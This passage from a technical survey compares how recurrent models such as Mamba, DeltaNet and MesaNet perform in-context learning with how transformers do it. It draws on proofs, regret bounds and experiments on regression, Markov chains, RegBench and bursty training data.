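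Linear attention takes gradient steps on a cruder loss than the delta rule does, $-v_t^\top Sk_t$. This loss keeps falling as the output grows in the direction of $v_t$, so the layer keeps adding to the state even when the output is already correct. When labels are noisy, a large $\beta_t$ in the delta rule makes the state follow the noise in the latest example.

### A theorem about transformers that holds for a recurrent layer

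The gradient-descent theory of in-context learning grew out of this correspondence. As Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) recount in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, von Oswald and others showed in 2023 that one layer of linear self-attention can perform one gradient step. This founding result already covers recurrent models, at least for one layer, although researchers usually associate it with transformers. The sum in the proof does not depend on the order of its terms and the query comes last, so a running sum gives the same prediction, which makes the layer a recurrent layer. In a deeper stack that lets every token attend to every other, later examples can change how the model represents earlier ones, which is impossible in a recurrent model that reads from left to right.

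The exact version of the theory fits a recurrent layer better than it fits softmax attention, which most of the transformers it was meant to explain use. With the same keys and values, a softmax head returns a weighted average of the labels, so its output can never exceed the largest label. After the first two examples above, the right answer for $x_q=(3,0)$ is 6, but the head cannot return more than 2. Softmax models can still carry out the rule with extra machinery. When all the scores are close to zero, $\exp(s)\approx1+s$ and softmax attention behaves much like linear attention. Arda and colleagues also cite constructions by Akyürek and others of transformers that run gradient descent.

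### What training finds in one Mamba layer

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*, proved that for one simplified Mamba layer it does. They drew the inputs and the hidden weights, both of dimension $d$, from a standard normal distribution and added no noise to the labels. Starting from random weights, gradient descent converges with high probability to a layer whose state holds an estimate $\hat w_l$ that follows

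$$\hat w_l=\alpha\,\hat w_{l-1}+(1-\alpha)\,c\,y_lx_l,\qquad \alpha=2^{-1/N}.$$

The constant $c$ is close to 2 when $N$ is large. Over a prompt of $N$ examples, the decay halves the oldest example's weight, and $c$ compensates for this loss.

Jiang and colleagues call this a variant of online gradient descent. Written as a correction to the previous estimate, it can be compared with the real thing:

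$$\text{Mamba: }\ \hat w_l=\hat w_{l-1}+(1-\alpha)\bigl(c\,y_lx_l-\hat w_{l-1}\bigr)$$

$$\text{online gradient descent: }\ \hat w_l=\hat w_{l-1}+\eta\bigl(y_lx_l-x_lx_l^\top\hat w_{l-1}\bigr)$$

Mamba's update and online gradient descent have the same form on average, since $x_lx_l^\top$ averages to the identity matrix for these inputs. They differ on any single example, because online gradient descent stops changing its estimate once its predictions are right, while Mamba's estimate keeps moving towards $c\,y_lx_l$. Mamba's estimate is a running average of the products $y_lx_l$ in which older products gradually count for less, so it is closer to linear attention with decay than to the delta rule.

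Jiang and colleagues proved that with $d$ weights and $N$ examples, the loss, half the mean squared error, is at most $3d(d+1)/(2N)$. For $d=4$ and $N=50$ that is 0.6, compared with 2 for a model that always predicts zero. Least squares, by contrast, would have no error after four noise-free examples, because they determine the four weights exactly. In the paper's simulations with $d=4$, the state's estimate gradually turned towards the hidden weights as the layer read more examples, and the loss stayed under the bound for prompts of 4 to 80 examples.

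They also contrast Mamba's mechanism with that of a transformer, which in the same kind of analysis averages the products $y_ix_i$ with equal weights. By their own formula, Mamba's weights on the oldest and newest examples differ by a factor of at most about two, and this difference comes from a decay rate they chose by hand. The proof holds the selection gate constant, gives each token both $x_i$ and $y_i$, and leaves out the short convolution and all further layers. Mamba still needs a key and a query that depend on the token, because a single layer of an older state-space model, with fixed $B$ and $C$, outputs a fixed weighted sum of its inputs and cannot form the product $y_ix_i$.

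### What a varying gate adds

Two other proofs allow the gate to depend on the token. In the one-layer Mamba that they study, the prediction is linear attention with an extra weight on each example:

$$\hat y_q=\sum_i G_i\,y_i\,z_i^\top Mz_q,\qquad G_i=g_i\prod_{j>i}(1-g_j)$$

Here $z_i$ is the vector of token $i$, $M$ combines the learned key and query matrices, $g_i$ is the selection gate, and the product is the fraction of example $i$ that remains in the state after later tokens are processed.

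*Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (Oh, Huang and Suzuki, 2025) uses this gate to learn nonlinear functions. The label in its task depends on the input through a single direction $u$, as in $y=z^3-3z$ with $z=u^\top x$, plus a little noise. The direction changes with each prompt, but the polynomial stays the same. Linear attention fails on this polynomial. Because $z$ is standard normal, $yz$ averages to $3-3=0$, and $y(z^2-1)$ also averages to zero. A state that sums the labels times the input's coordinates, or times products of two coordinates, therefore collects only noise about $u$.

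The gate avoids this problem because it depends on the label. It multiplies $y$ by a nonlinear function of $y$, so the state also receives a $y^2$ term, and $y^2(z^2-1)$ averages to 36. The state therefore carries information about the direction $u$, and higher powers of $y$ supply its sign. Oh and colleagues call this test-time feature learning. If the possible directions lie in an $r$-dimensional space, the number of examples their theorem requires grows roughly as $r^3$, or as $r^6$ for polynomials with $g(z)=g(-z)$. In earlier bounds for linear transformers, the exponent grows with the degree of the polynomial, so those bounds require many more examples at high degrees. Softmax transformers achieve rates similar to Mamba's, using the softmax instead of a gate to transform the labels nonlinearly.

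Their proof greatly simplifies training. The Mamba layer is trained for a single gradient step, and then only the small network on top of it is trained. The gate's parameters are fixed so that forgetting is negligible. The theorem also requires training prompts longer than $d^8$ examples, which for $d=32$ is about a trillion. In experiments with $d=32$, $r=8$ and prompts of 64 examples, a 12-layer Mamba and a 6-layer transformer performed about equally well, and both outperformed a standard kernel method that was given the relevant coordinates in advance. With training prompts of only 16 examples, the transformer got much worse and Mamba hardly changed. These results support the claim that Mamba can learn such functions, although the theorem requires far longer prompts than the experiments used.

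The gate can also keep bad examples out of the state. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies two-label classification in which some examples contain an extra "outlier" pattern and an unreliable label. For instance, every review that mentions James Bond might be labelled "positive", whatever the review says. Linear attention in effect takes a vote among the examples that resemble the query, and Li and colleagues could guarantee the right answer only if fewer than half of the examples were outliers. A trained Mamba layer gives outliers a gate near zero, which keeps them out of the state and protects what it already holds. For prompts of the same length as in training, the guarantee then holds up to the proportion of outliers seen in training, which can be close to one.

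In a simulation with 60% outliers in training, Mamba's error stayed below 1% even with nearly 80% outliers in the test prompts, while the linear transformer failed above 50%. The gap was smaller on real film reviews with three quarters of the examples contaminated. Mamba got 74.1% right and the linear transformer 70.2% when the outliers were farthest from the query, compared with 72.0% and 69.8% when they were closest. Both bounds are sufficient conditions, so they do not prove that linear attention must fail when more than half the examples are outliers. The test outliers also had to resemble those in training. Li and colleagues note that large softmax transformers can be robust too.

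Mamba's sensitivity to position comes from the same gate. Each clean example gets roughly half the weight of the next clean example closer to the query. The resulting weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average of three examples, however long the prompt is. This matters little when one clean example is enough to determine the label, but it would ruin the regression estimate of Jiang and colleagues, which needs a memory as long as the prompt. A layer has to learn during training how fast to forget, and the right rate depends on the task.

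### Counting transitions in a Markov chain

All of these proofs place an input and its label on the same token, whereas in text the model has to pair them itself. *From Markov to Laplace* shows how one Mamba layer does this on the simplest Markov chains, where only the latest symbol matters for the next. The best prediction is a formula known as Laplace smoothing:

$$p(\text{next}=j)=\frac{n_j+\lambda}{n+m\lambda}$$

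Here $n$ is the number of earlier occurrences of the current symbol, $n_j$ is the number of those followed by $j$, and $m$ is the number of different symbols. The constant $\lambda$ depends on how the chains are drawn and equals 1 if all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand. In the sequence 0 1 1 0 1 0, the current symbol 0 has occurred twice before and was followed by 1 both times, so with $\lambda=1$ the next symbol is 1 with probability $(2+1)/(2+2)=3/4$. This calculation is exact Bayesian inference over all possible chains.

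A recurrent layer can do the counting with a convolution that spans two tokens. Write $e_a$ for the unit vector of symbol $a$ and $s_t$ for the symbol at step $t$. The core of the construction is then

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+e_{s_t}e_{s_{t-1}}^\top,\qquad S_te_{s_t}=(n_1,\dots,n_m)^\top.$$

As in single-layer induction, the convolution supplies the previous symbol as the key. Each step adds one to the count for the latest transition, and the read returns the counts for every symbol that has followed the current one. The output layer then adds $\lambda$ and normalises.

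The proof gives exact weights for this procedure in a simplified Mamba-2, but the evidence that training finds them is only experimental. In trained models, the decay factor was close to 1, so earlier inputs barely faded from the state, and the keys of irrelevant transitions were nearly perpendicular to the query. A one-layer Mamba closely matched the best prediction, a two-layer transformer matched it less closely, and a one-layer transformer failed. Mamba also failed without the convolution, but a version that kept the convolution and dropped the other nonlinear parts did as well as the full model.

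The decay factor mattered once the chain could change. In one experiment, a special symbol appeared about 1% of the time and marked the start of a new chain. The best strategy at that symbol is to discard all counts, and the trained model did this by setting the decay factor to zero there and to one everywhere else.

If each symbol depends on the last $k$ symbols, the convolution has to span $k+1$ tokens. The state must also hold counts for every possible context, of which there are $2^k$ in binary sequences. The paper proves that a recurrent model of any depth needs a state that grows at least in proportion to $2^k$ to closely match the best prediction. The best known transformer construction needs three layers and a width proportional to $k$. The convolution also helps with ordinary text, but less. In models of about 14.5 million parameters trained on Wikipedia articles, adding it lowered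 perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 30.7 to 27.6 in Mamba-2 and from 29.3 to 28.7 in a transformer. Its benefit shrank in deeper models, possibly because other layers can do the same thing.

### Regret and belief geometry

Arda and colleagues bring pairing, averaging and lookup into one regression problem. The label that arrives at step $s$ belongs to an input from that step or an earlier one, and a routing rule determines which. The model makes a prediction at every step, and the measure is its regret, the total squared error in excess of the best possible predictor's:

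$$\text{Reg}_T=\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb E\bigl[(\hat y_t-\hat y_t^{*})^2\bigr]$$

Here $\hat y_t$ is the model's prediction and $\hat y_t^{*}$ is the best predictor's. The model's average error approaches the best predictor's if regret grows more slowly than $T$, for example as $\sqrt T$, but not if regret grows in proportion to $T$.

The best predictor has three jobs. It pairs each label with its input, combines the pairs into an estimate of the hidden weights, and finds the input to which it should apply the estimate. With normally distributed data and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate is

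$$\hat w^{*}=\Bigl(\sigma^2\Sigma_w^{-1}+\sum_i x_ix_i^\top\Bigr)^{-1}\sum_i y_ix_i,$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance of the hidden weights. The sum on the right is what linear attention stores, and the matrix in front corrects for overlap between the inputs. For the three examples at the start of this section that sum was $(3,0)$. With negligible noise, the correction turns it into

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix},$$

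the right answer. In linear regression, then, the gradient-descent and Bayesian theories differ only by this matrix.

"Belief geometry" is the authors' name for treating predictions as vectors whose squared length is their mean square. The excess error then splits into perpendicular parts, as in Pythagoras's theorem. One part of the prediction does not come from applying any estimate to the right input, another comes from an estimate that is not a weighted sum of the correct pairs, and the last comes from giving the pairs the wrong weights. From the split follows a lower bound:

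$$\text{Reg}_T\ \ge\ \sum_t B_t\,(1-a_tf_t)$$

$B_t$ is the mean square of the best prediction. The alignment $a_t$ is the squared cosine between the model's implied estimate and the best estimate. The fidelity $f_t$ is the share of the mean square of the model's prediction that comes from applying its implied estimate to the right input. Both $a_t$ and $f_t$ lie between 0 and 1. A model with perfect alignment whose fidelity stays at 0.9 loses at least a tenth of $B_t$ at every step.

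### Maintaining an estimate

In the simplest case, each label arrives with its own input, and the only difficulty is how to weight the input-label pairs. Arda and colleagues compare one layer of linear attention over the last $L$ tokens with one recurrent layer that has a fixed decay. Both are stationary, meaning a pair's weight depends only on its age. A short memory gives noisy estimates, but a long one gives each pair a small weight, so the estimate is far too small at the start, when there are few pairs.

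Exponential decay offers the best trade-off of any stationary rule. For one-dimensional inputs with all variances equal to 1 and $T=10{,}000$, the formulas give a regret of about 173 with the best decay factor (about 0.994 per token) and about 200 with the best attention window (300 tokens). In more dimensions, the recurrent layer can improve further by using a different decay rate for each direction.

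This result shows a narrower advantage for recurrence than it seems, because linear attention without a window is itself a recurrent model with no decay. The theorem therefore compares gradual decay with a sharp cutoff. Dividing by the number of tokens read so far, a simple stand-in for what softmax does, lets both kinds of model beat the stationary limit.

The comparison does predict which patterns practical models learn most readily. Arda and colleagues trained a one-layer Llama-type transformer and a one-layer Mamba-2 to estimate a number from noisy observations. When the number was constant, so that all observations should count equally, Mamba-2's error was 1.9 times the transformer's. When the number drifted, so that older observations should count less, the transformer's error was 4.3 times Mamba-2's. Starting each model from weights that favoured the pattern it handled worse removed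 60% to 70% of its error on that task. Both models can therefore represent either pattern, but they differ in what they learn within a short training run (450 updates here).

### Pairing by position

In the next case, each label arrives $K$ steps after its input. A single layer of linear attention can't match inputs to their labels, and neither can a single recurrent layer whose convolution spans $K$ tokens or fewer, so the regret of both grows linearly with $T$ at any width. One recurrent layer with a convolution of $K+1$ tokens reaches a regret of order $\sqrt T$, while attention needs a second layer to reach the same rate.

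Attention also needs more memory than the recurrent layer. The recurrent layer uses its convolution to reach back $K$ steps and its state to hold the estimate, so its memory does not grow with $T$. Attention has to use its window for both, and Arda and colleagues proved that at any fixed depth, with or without softmax, the window must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt T$.

They tested this on a task with 30 options and rewards that arrived 16 steps after each choice. A score of 0 meant no better than ignoring the history, and 1 meant optimal. One-layer transformers scored below 0.01. Mamba-2 stayed near zero with a convolution of 16 tokens and began to work at 17. Among models scoring at least 0.8, the smallest transformer stored 25,697 numbers, including parameters, and the smallest Mamba-2 stored 4,909. However, Mamba's usual convolution spans only four tokens, so this storage advantage at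 longer delays depends on a wider one. They also set some initial weights to favour a delay of 16 and reported the best of at least 20 runs per configuration, so the scores show what the models can do rather than what training usually produces.

### Looking up by content

The last case replaces the fixed delay with keys. Each label belongs to the input that came with the previous occurrence of the same key. The $R$ keys appear in a new random order in each cycle, and their vectors overlap because they have only about $\log R$ dimensions.

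Rough matching is enough for forming the estimate, because wrong pairs average out over time, but not for the prediction, which requires one particular input. Linear attention with fixed depth fails here at any width, because a linear map cannot turn short, overlapping keys into $R$ independent directions. Two attention layers with softmax succeed with a width of order $\log R$, because softmax picks out the best match sharply. A recurrent model with sigmoid gates in its first layer needs a total state size of at least order $R/\log R$, and a construction with a state proportional to $R$ succeeds.

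This lower bound would hold even for numbers of unlimited precision because, unlike the copying theorem, it does not count bits. The exponential gap is in width, though, not total memory. The attention window in the construction covers about $\sqrt T$ tokens, and the theorem assumes that $R$ is much smaller than that, so attention still stores more numbers overall.

In a version of the reward task with keys, Arda and colleagues looked for the smallest size at which two-layer models scored at least 0.8:

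| Number of keys | Transformer: attention width | Mamba-2: state size per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 16 | 10 | 256 |
| 32 | 12 | 1,024 |
| 64 | 12 | 4,096 |
| 128 | 24 | none up to 16,384 |

The transformer's width hardly changed, while Mamba-2's state size grew with the square of the number of keys. The lower bound requires only roughly linear growth, so either practical models need more state than the bound requires or training fails to find the better solutions. Training was at least part of the problem, because with 128 keys the largest state scored 0.19 and a state half that size scored 0.28, even though a larger state can always reproduce what a smaller one does. On a related task with simpler rewards, Mamba-2 reached 0.8 with 128 keys.

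Removing softmax kept the transformer below 0.8 in every configuration, as the theory predicts. Holding Mamba-2's decay constant did not change which configurations reached 0.8. Mamba-2 stayed below 0.8 in every configuration only when the experimenters also removed the nonlinear functions it applies to keys and values before writing them. The theorem omits these functions, which evidently provide a second way to separate similar keys, independent of the selection gate.

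## Experiments that train both kinds of model on the same function-learning tasks

The proofs cover one or two simplified layers. To see what complete models learn, researchers train a recurrent model and a transformer on the same artificial task and compare their errors. Many of them use a design that Garg and others proposed in 2022. For each training sequence, the experimenter draws a new function $f$ from some class, such as linear functions of 20 variables, and builds a prompt from random inputs and their labels:

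$$x_1,\ f(x_1),\ x_2,\ f(x_2),\ \dots,\ x_N,\ f(x_N)$$

The model predicts each label from everything before it, and training reduces its average error over all positions and many functions. At test time the function is new and the weights stay fixed, so any drop in error as pairs accumulate comes from the prompt. A perfect learner of noise-free linear functions of 20 variables would make no errors after 20 pairs. Inputs and labels are separate tokens, unlike in the regression proof of Jiang and colleagues, so the model must also learn to pair them.

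### An LSTM that learned to learn

Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell used the same idea in *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent* (2001), long before transformers existed. At each step, a recurrent network received a new input together with the correct output for the previous one. Its weights stayed fixed after training, so only its activations could carry what it had learned about the current function. A companion paper, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell's *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (2001), also describes the experiments.

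Of the recurrent networks tested, only the LSTM succeeded on every class of functions. With six memory cells, it needed about ten examples to learn any of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, including exclusive-or. The hardest class was quadratic functions of two variables. A larger LSTM learned a new one from 30 to 35 examples, although six exact examples are in principle enough to determine its six coefficients.

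Younger and colleagues also found that the Boolean learner's memory cells gave each of the 16 functions a four-cell binary code. For a class with three continuous parameters, the cells held three continuous values. The quadratic learner produced a signal that shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps, which they thought gave early errors more influence. An online update with a step size of $1/t$ computes a plain average, so the signal could also have helped the network weight its examples evenly. They attributed the LSTM's success to memory that does not decay and to gates that control what enters it.

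### Mamba and a transformer on nine tasks

Park, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, trained both kinds of model from scratch on nine tasks:

| Task | What the model must infer from the prompt | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 20 weights | good | good |
| Sparse linear regression | 20 weights, all but 3 of them zero | good | good |
| Neural network | a network with 100 hidden units | good | good |
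| Decision tree | a tree of depth 4 | good | weaker |
| Regression with varied outliers | 20 weights, with about half the pairs useless | good | weaker |
| Regression with identical outliers | 20 weights, with about 90% of the pairs useless | weaker | good |
| Sparse parity | which 2 of 10 signs to multiply | chance level | good |
| Network with visible steps | a network whose 8 hidden values appear in the prompt | good | good |
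| Vector recall | 32 pairs of random vectors | good | fails |

For most tasks, they used models of four sizes, from about 0.4 million to 90 million parameters, and kept parameter counts roughly equal across architectures. They also estimated training compute by counting multiplications, and compared the best models at each level of compute. Small differences in the results may still reflect tuning. Mamba improved considerably more than the transformer on linear regression when they switched to the optimiser settings usual for language models.

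Comparing Mamba with two other models helps show which parts of its design matter. S4 is an older state-space model that updates its state in the same way at every token. S4-Mamba uses S4's fixed update but keeps the rest of Mamba's design. On linear regression, the performance gap between S4-Mamba and Mamba was much smaller than the gap between S4 and S4-Mamba, so input-dependent selection contributed less than the rest of the design. Selection mattered more when the functions to be learned were neural networks or decision trees.

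A single layer with a fixed update cannot form the products $y_ix_i$ that regression needs, but each S4-Mamba block also multiplies the output of its recurrence by a function of the current token. At the token for $y_i$, a first block could recover $x_i$ from its state and multiply it by $y_i$. A second block could add up these products and multiply the sum by $x_q$ at the query, which would give the same prediction as linear attention. This is only a possible construction, since Park and colleagues did not look inside the trained models.

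The outlier tasks bear on Li and colleagues' proof that a Mamba layer can use its gate to ignore bad examples. Mamba beat the transformer when about 90% of the pairs were the same dummy pair, especially when the test prompts contained no outliers. But S4, which has no such gate, also did well on the prompts without outliers, so the gate is not the only way to ignore a fixed outlier. When the outliers varied, the transformer did better, so having a gate did not give Mamba an advantage there.

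### Parity, recall and a hybrid

In sparse parity, each input is ten values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of two of them, always the same two within a prompt. A learner could keep a running sum for each of the 45 possible pairs. After each example, it would multiply the label by the pair's two values and add the result to that pair's sum. The sum for the right pair grows by one every time, while the others stay near zero on average. A recurrent state can easily hold 45 sums, and a two-layer Mamba solved the task. Transformers with up to 24 layers did no better than guessing, even after a million training steps.

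Park and colleagues then put a single Mamba block in front of a transformer and removed its positional encoding, the signal that tells a transformer where each token stands. This model learned parity almost as efficiently as Mamba. Attention layers therefore do not prevent a model from learning parity, although a plain transformer did not learn it in training. S4-Mamba also learned the task, so input-dependent selection is not needed. Park and colleagues suspect that the convolution or the multiplication in each block helps.

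The ranking reversed on vector recall. With 16 queries and models of width 128, Mamba's mean squared error was 0.15, while the best transformer's was less than one millionth. Park and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's limited state. But the 32 keys and 32 values contain only 1,280 numbers, and this Mamba's state holds about 33,000 if each channel has 16, as their compute estimates assume. Mamba's failure at this size is therefore more likely due to how it learned to use its state than to a lack of room. Adding one attention layer in the middle of the model reduced the error to 0.00006.

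Their hybrid, MambaFormer, alternates attention with Mamba blocks, starts with a Mamba block and has no positional encoding. It performed about as well as the better of the two pure models on all nine tasks. A hybrid without the initial Mamba block also learned parity, but much more slowly. Cooper and colleagues later found a similar effect of layer order in selective copying.

### Answers that improve from layer to layer

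Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, repeated four of the regression tasks with models of about 9.5 million parameters. On linear regression, Mamba and the transformer both closely matched least squares up to 40 examples, the prompt length used in training. On longer prompts, all three Mamba runs got substantially worse, while two of the three transformer runs barely changed.

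The one-layer Mamba of Jiang and colleagues suggests how this could happen. Its decay rate depends on the training length $N$, and by their formula its average estimate after $l$ examples is about

$$2\,(1-2^{-l/N})\,w,$$

where $w$ is the true weight vector. This is right at $l=N$, but at $l=4N$ it is 1.875 times too large. The effect is not universal, because both of Grazzi and colleagues' models kept improving beyond the training length on neural networks and decision trees.

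In these tests S4 did much worse than least squares throughout. Grazzi and colleagues suggest that its fixed update is the cause. The S4-Mamba result makes this doubtful for linear regression, since that model also has a fixed update, though the two studies used different input distributions.

They also examined how the answer develops inside the network. They took the vector at the query after each layer and passed it through the model's final output step, as if that layer were the last. They corrected the result with a scale and a shift, fitted on ten other queries for the same function. A probe with two adjustable numbers cannot do the regression itself, so a good prediction must come from the model.

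On linear regression, the logarithm of the error fell almost linearly from layer to layer in both Mamba and the transformer. On decision trees, the error stayed high for more than half the layers. With 160 examples, Mamba reached a good answer in its middle layers, but its later layers made that answer worse.

Grazzi and colleagues conclude that both models appear to refine their answers iteratively, but the probe does not identify the procedure. For comparison, the researchers ran 24 steps of gradient descent, one for each Mamba layer, and it ended with a larger error than Mamba. The inputs varied 400 times as much in some directions as in others, which makes gradient descent slow. The delta rule also takes its gradient steps from token to token within one layer, while this probe measures progress from layer to layer, so it does not show whether Mamba's state carries out online gradient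 descent.

### Learning a random language

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a task closer to text. Each prompt in its benchmark, RegBench, contains 10 to 20 strings from a newly invented language, and the model must predict each next symbol. An automaton with 4 to 12 states generates the language. Each state allows one to four symbols, all equally likely, and each symbol leads to a particular next state. A prediction counts as correct if the language allows the model's top choice at that point.

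One study compared ten architectures, including an LSTM, Mamba, two kinds of linear attention and the transformer. On simple associative recall with 40 symbols, all except S4 succeeded after 5,000 training examples. On RegBench, the transformer was clearly ahead, and most of the others needed a very large training set to match a program that only counts which symbols have followed the last few symbols. No architecture did well with only one layer.

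Park and colleagues repeated the test with longer training. After 15 passes over the data, Mamba was correct 69.4% of the time, compared with the 92.6% that Akyürek and colleagues reported for the transformer. After 120 passes, Mamba reached 87.8% and the transformer 98.9%. Park and colleagues' hybrids scored above 99% after 15 passes, but this result should be treated with caution because the reported perplexities are implausibly low. With one to four equally likely next symbols, even a predictor that knows the language has a perplexity of about 2.2. Park and colleagues report 1.01 for the hybrids and 1.10 for the transformer after 120 passes, which no model that sees only earlier symbols should reach on new strings.

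On GINC, another artificial language dataset, an LSTM with 29 million parameters got 96.4% right, while a transformer with 86 million got 84.2% and Mamba 87.1%. A difference between the two benchmarks may explain the reversal. GINC's test prompts come from a fixed set of sources that appeared in training, so the model only has to recognise the source, whereas RegBench uses languages that did not appear in training.

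### N-gram heads

To find out how transformers solve RegBench, Akyürek and colleagues inspected one with eight layers and one attention head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token, so that later layers could identify the last two symbols. The head in layer 5 attended to whatever had followed earlier occurrences of the same two symbols. This is an induction head that matches more than one symbol, which the researchers call an n-gram head (an n-gram is a run of $n$ symbols).

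The transformer's predictions also resembled predictions made by counting. Akyürek and colleagues measured the distance between predictions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Over the first 100 symbols, a 12-layer transformer's predictions were 0.21 from those of a program that counts three-symbol runs and 0.36 from the true probabilities. They were closest, at 0.16, to those of a small network given only each symbol's overall frequency and how often it had followed the last one or two symbols. The symbol frequencies were also easier to decode from the transformer's activations than from other models' activations.

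A fixed-size memory does not obviously rule out success on this task. The automaton has at most 48 transitions, so a complete description takes fewer than 400 bits. A recurrent state can hold that much, although inferring the automaton from examples may take more memory. Transformers did not seem to infer it either, since the layer-5 head matched recent symbols rather than automaton states.

Attention patterns and decoded frequencies are correlational evidence. Akyürek and colleagues therefore also built n-gram heads by hand and inserted them into recurrent models as extra layers. The output of such a head at position $i$ is

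$$W_1h_i+W_2\,\frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{j\in M_i}h_j,$$

where $h_i$ is the vector at position $i$ and $M_i$ contains the positions that directly follow an earlier occurrence of the last $n$ symbols. Only the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned. They tried this on RetNet, a linear-attention model with a fixed decay, and on gated linear attention (GLA), in which the decay depends on the token. After training on 2,500 prompts, the models had these accuracies:

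| Model | No added heads | Match 1 symbol | Match 1 and 2 | Match 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 80.0% | 81.4% | 92.5% | 94.0% |
| GLA | 52.6% | 81.9% | 92.9% | 94.6% |

The transformer without added heads scored 92.6%. Adding heads that match two symbols was thus enough to bring both recurrent models up to its level, which supports the idea that they had lacked this operation. The result does not show that recurrent layers can learn it, because the matching was built in. The new heads also need a record of every earlier context, so these models no longer have a fixed-size memory.

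Unlike Mamba, GLA does not use a short convolution (*Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, 2024), so it has no built-in way to combine a token with its predecessor. This may explain the large effect of one-symbol heads on GLA.

### Newer recurrent models

These 2024 rankings are now out of date. In *Integral DeltaNet*, Oh, Yun and colleagues (2026) compare their model with Gated DeltaNet and two of its successors, one with a separate decay for each key channel and the other with separate gates for erasing and writing. Their tests cover language modelling, common-sense reasoning, retrieval and long contexts, but not function learning.

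von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, did run newer models on RegBench. Their own layer keeps two matrices:

$$G_t=\gamma_tG_{t-1}+\beta_tv_tk_t^\top,\qquad H_t=\gamma_tH_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tk_t^\top,\qquad o_t=G_t(H_t+\Lambda)^{-1}q_t$$

The first matrix is the usual state of linear attention, with a decay $\gamma_t$ and a write strength $\beta_t$. The second records how much the keys overlap, and a learned diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ keeps its inverse stable. The layer uses this inverse to correct linear attention's sum, so that it fits all the pairs so far by regularised least squares instead of taking one gradient step per token. This takes more computation, because the layer has to solve a system of equations at every token.

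On RegBench, MesaNet matched transformers and outperformed the other recurrent models, including Mamba-2, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. The transformer's lead in the 2024 experiments therefore did not result from a general limit of recurrent models.

The standard design may hide other differences, because it draws the examples in a prompt independently, while neighbouring pieces of text are usually related. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, compared linear and softmax attention on regression with correlated inputs. When only the examples are correlated with one another, $\ell$ of them are worth as much as

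$$\ell_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell$$

independent ones. Here $\rho$ is the noise variance, and $k_2$ equals 1 for independent examples and grows with the correlation. With little noise and $k_2=2$, 100 examples are worth about 50. The formula comes from a simplified linear-attention model, but it also described the softmax models well.

Every model's error fell when the query resembled the examples just before it, but it fell much more with softmax attention, which can concentrate on those examples. Experiments with independent examples would not show this advantage.

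### From trained-for tasks to text

Success in these experiments shows that an architecture can carry out a learning procedure and can acquire it through training. But the training data consist entirely of the task, and the loss rewards in-context learning at every label. Training on ordinary text rewards in-context learning less directly and along with many other skills, so the same architecture may not acquire the same procedure from text.

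Average loss on text is a poor guide to how well an architecture learns a new language in context, as the results of Akyürek and colleagues show. They trained 340-million-parameter models on web text. GLA without n-gram heads reached a perplexity of 15.65, better than the transformer's 16.96, although it had been far behind on RegBench. Adding n-gram heads helped all the models, especially the transformer, whose perplexity fell to 15.82.

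von Oswald and colleagues trained the same kinds of layer on both artificial tasks and text. MesaNet and the transformer were both perfect when trained directly on a simple recall task. After training on 50 billion tokens of text, with a billion parameters each, they scored 41.8% and 52.3% on recall from real documents. The deficit did not extend to every task: with 100 examples of unscrambling words, MesaNet got 10.1% right and the transformer 7.0%. The transformer was better at translation from 50 examples.

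Text pretraining does give Mamba some few-shot ability. Grazzi and colleagues tested pretrained models on 27 simple language tasks, with five examples per prompt. The largest Mamba, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, was about as accurate as the 6-billion-parameter transformer GPT-J and came close to LLaMA 7B. It also did better than a similarly sized RWKV, another recurrent model. But tasks such as naming a country's capital or translating a word draw on knowledge already in the weights, and the examples mainly show which task to perform. A model could therefore do well on them without being able to learn a new function from the prompt.

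## Experiments on which training data produce in-context learning

Ordinary text, unlike function-learning data, often lets a model predict the next word from information stored in its weights. According to the data theory of in-context learning, features such as burstiness lead a model to use the context anyway. Researchers can test this by varying the training data for one architecture or by training several architectures on the same data.

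### Images with fixed labels

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, built training sequences that a model could solve in two ways. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Every sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, then a ninth image whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the label. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth image's character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could instead read the label from the context. A second character also appeared three times, so the model could not succeed by choosing the most common label.

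Two tests distinguished these strategies. To measure in-context learning, the researchers showed the model two characters that had never appeared in training, four times each, and randomly labelled one 0 and the other 1. The model can get the right label only from the context, and guessing scores 50%. To measure memorisation, they asked for the label of a character from training that did not appear in the context.

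A 12-layer transformer learned better in context and memorised less well as the share of bursty training sequences increased. With 90% bursty sequences, raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. So did making the labels harder to memorise by using 20 drawings of each character instead of one. In-context learning also improved when a character could have different labels in different sequences.

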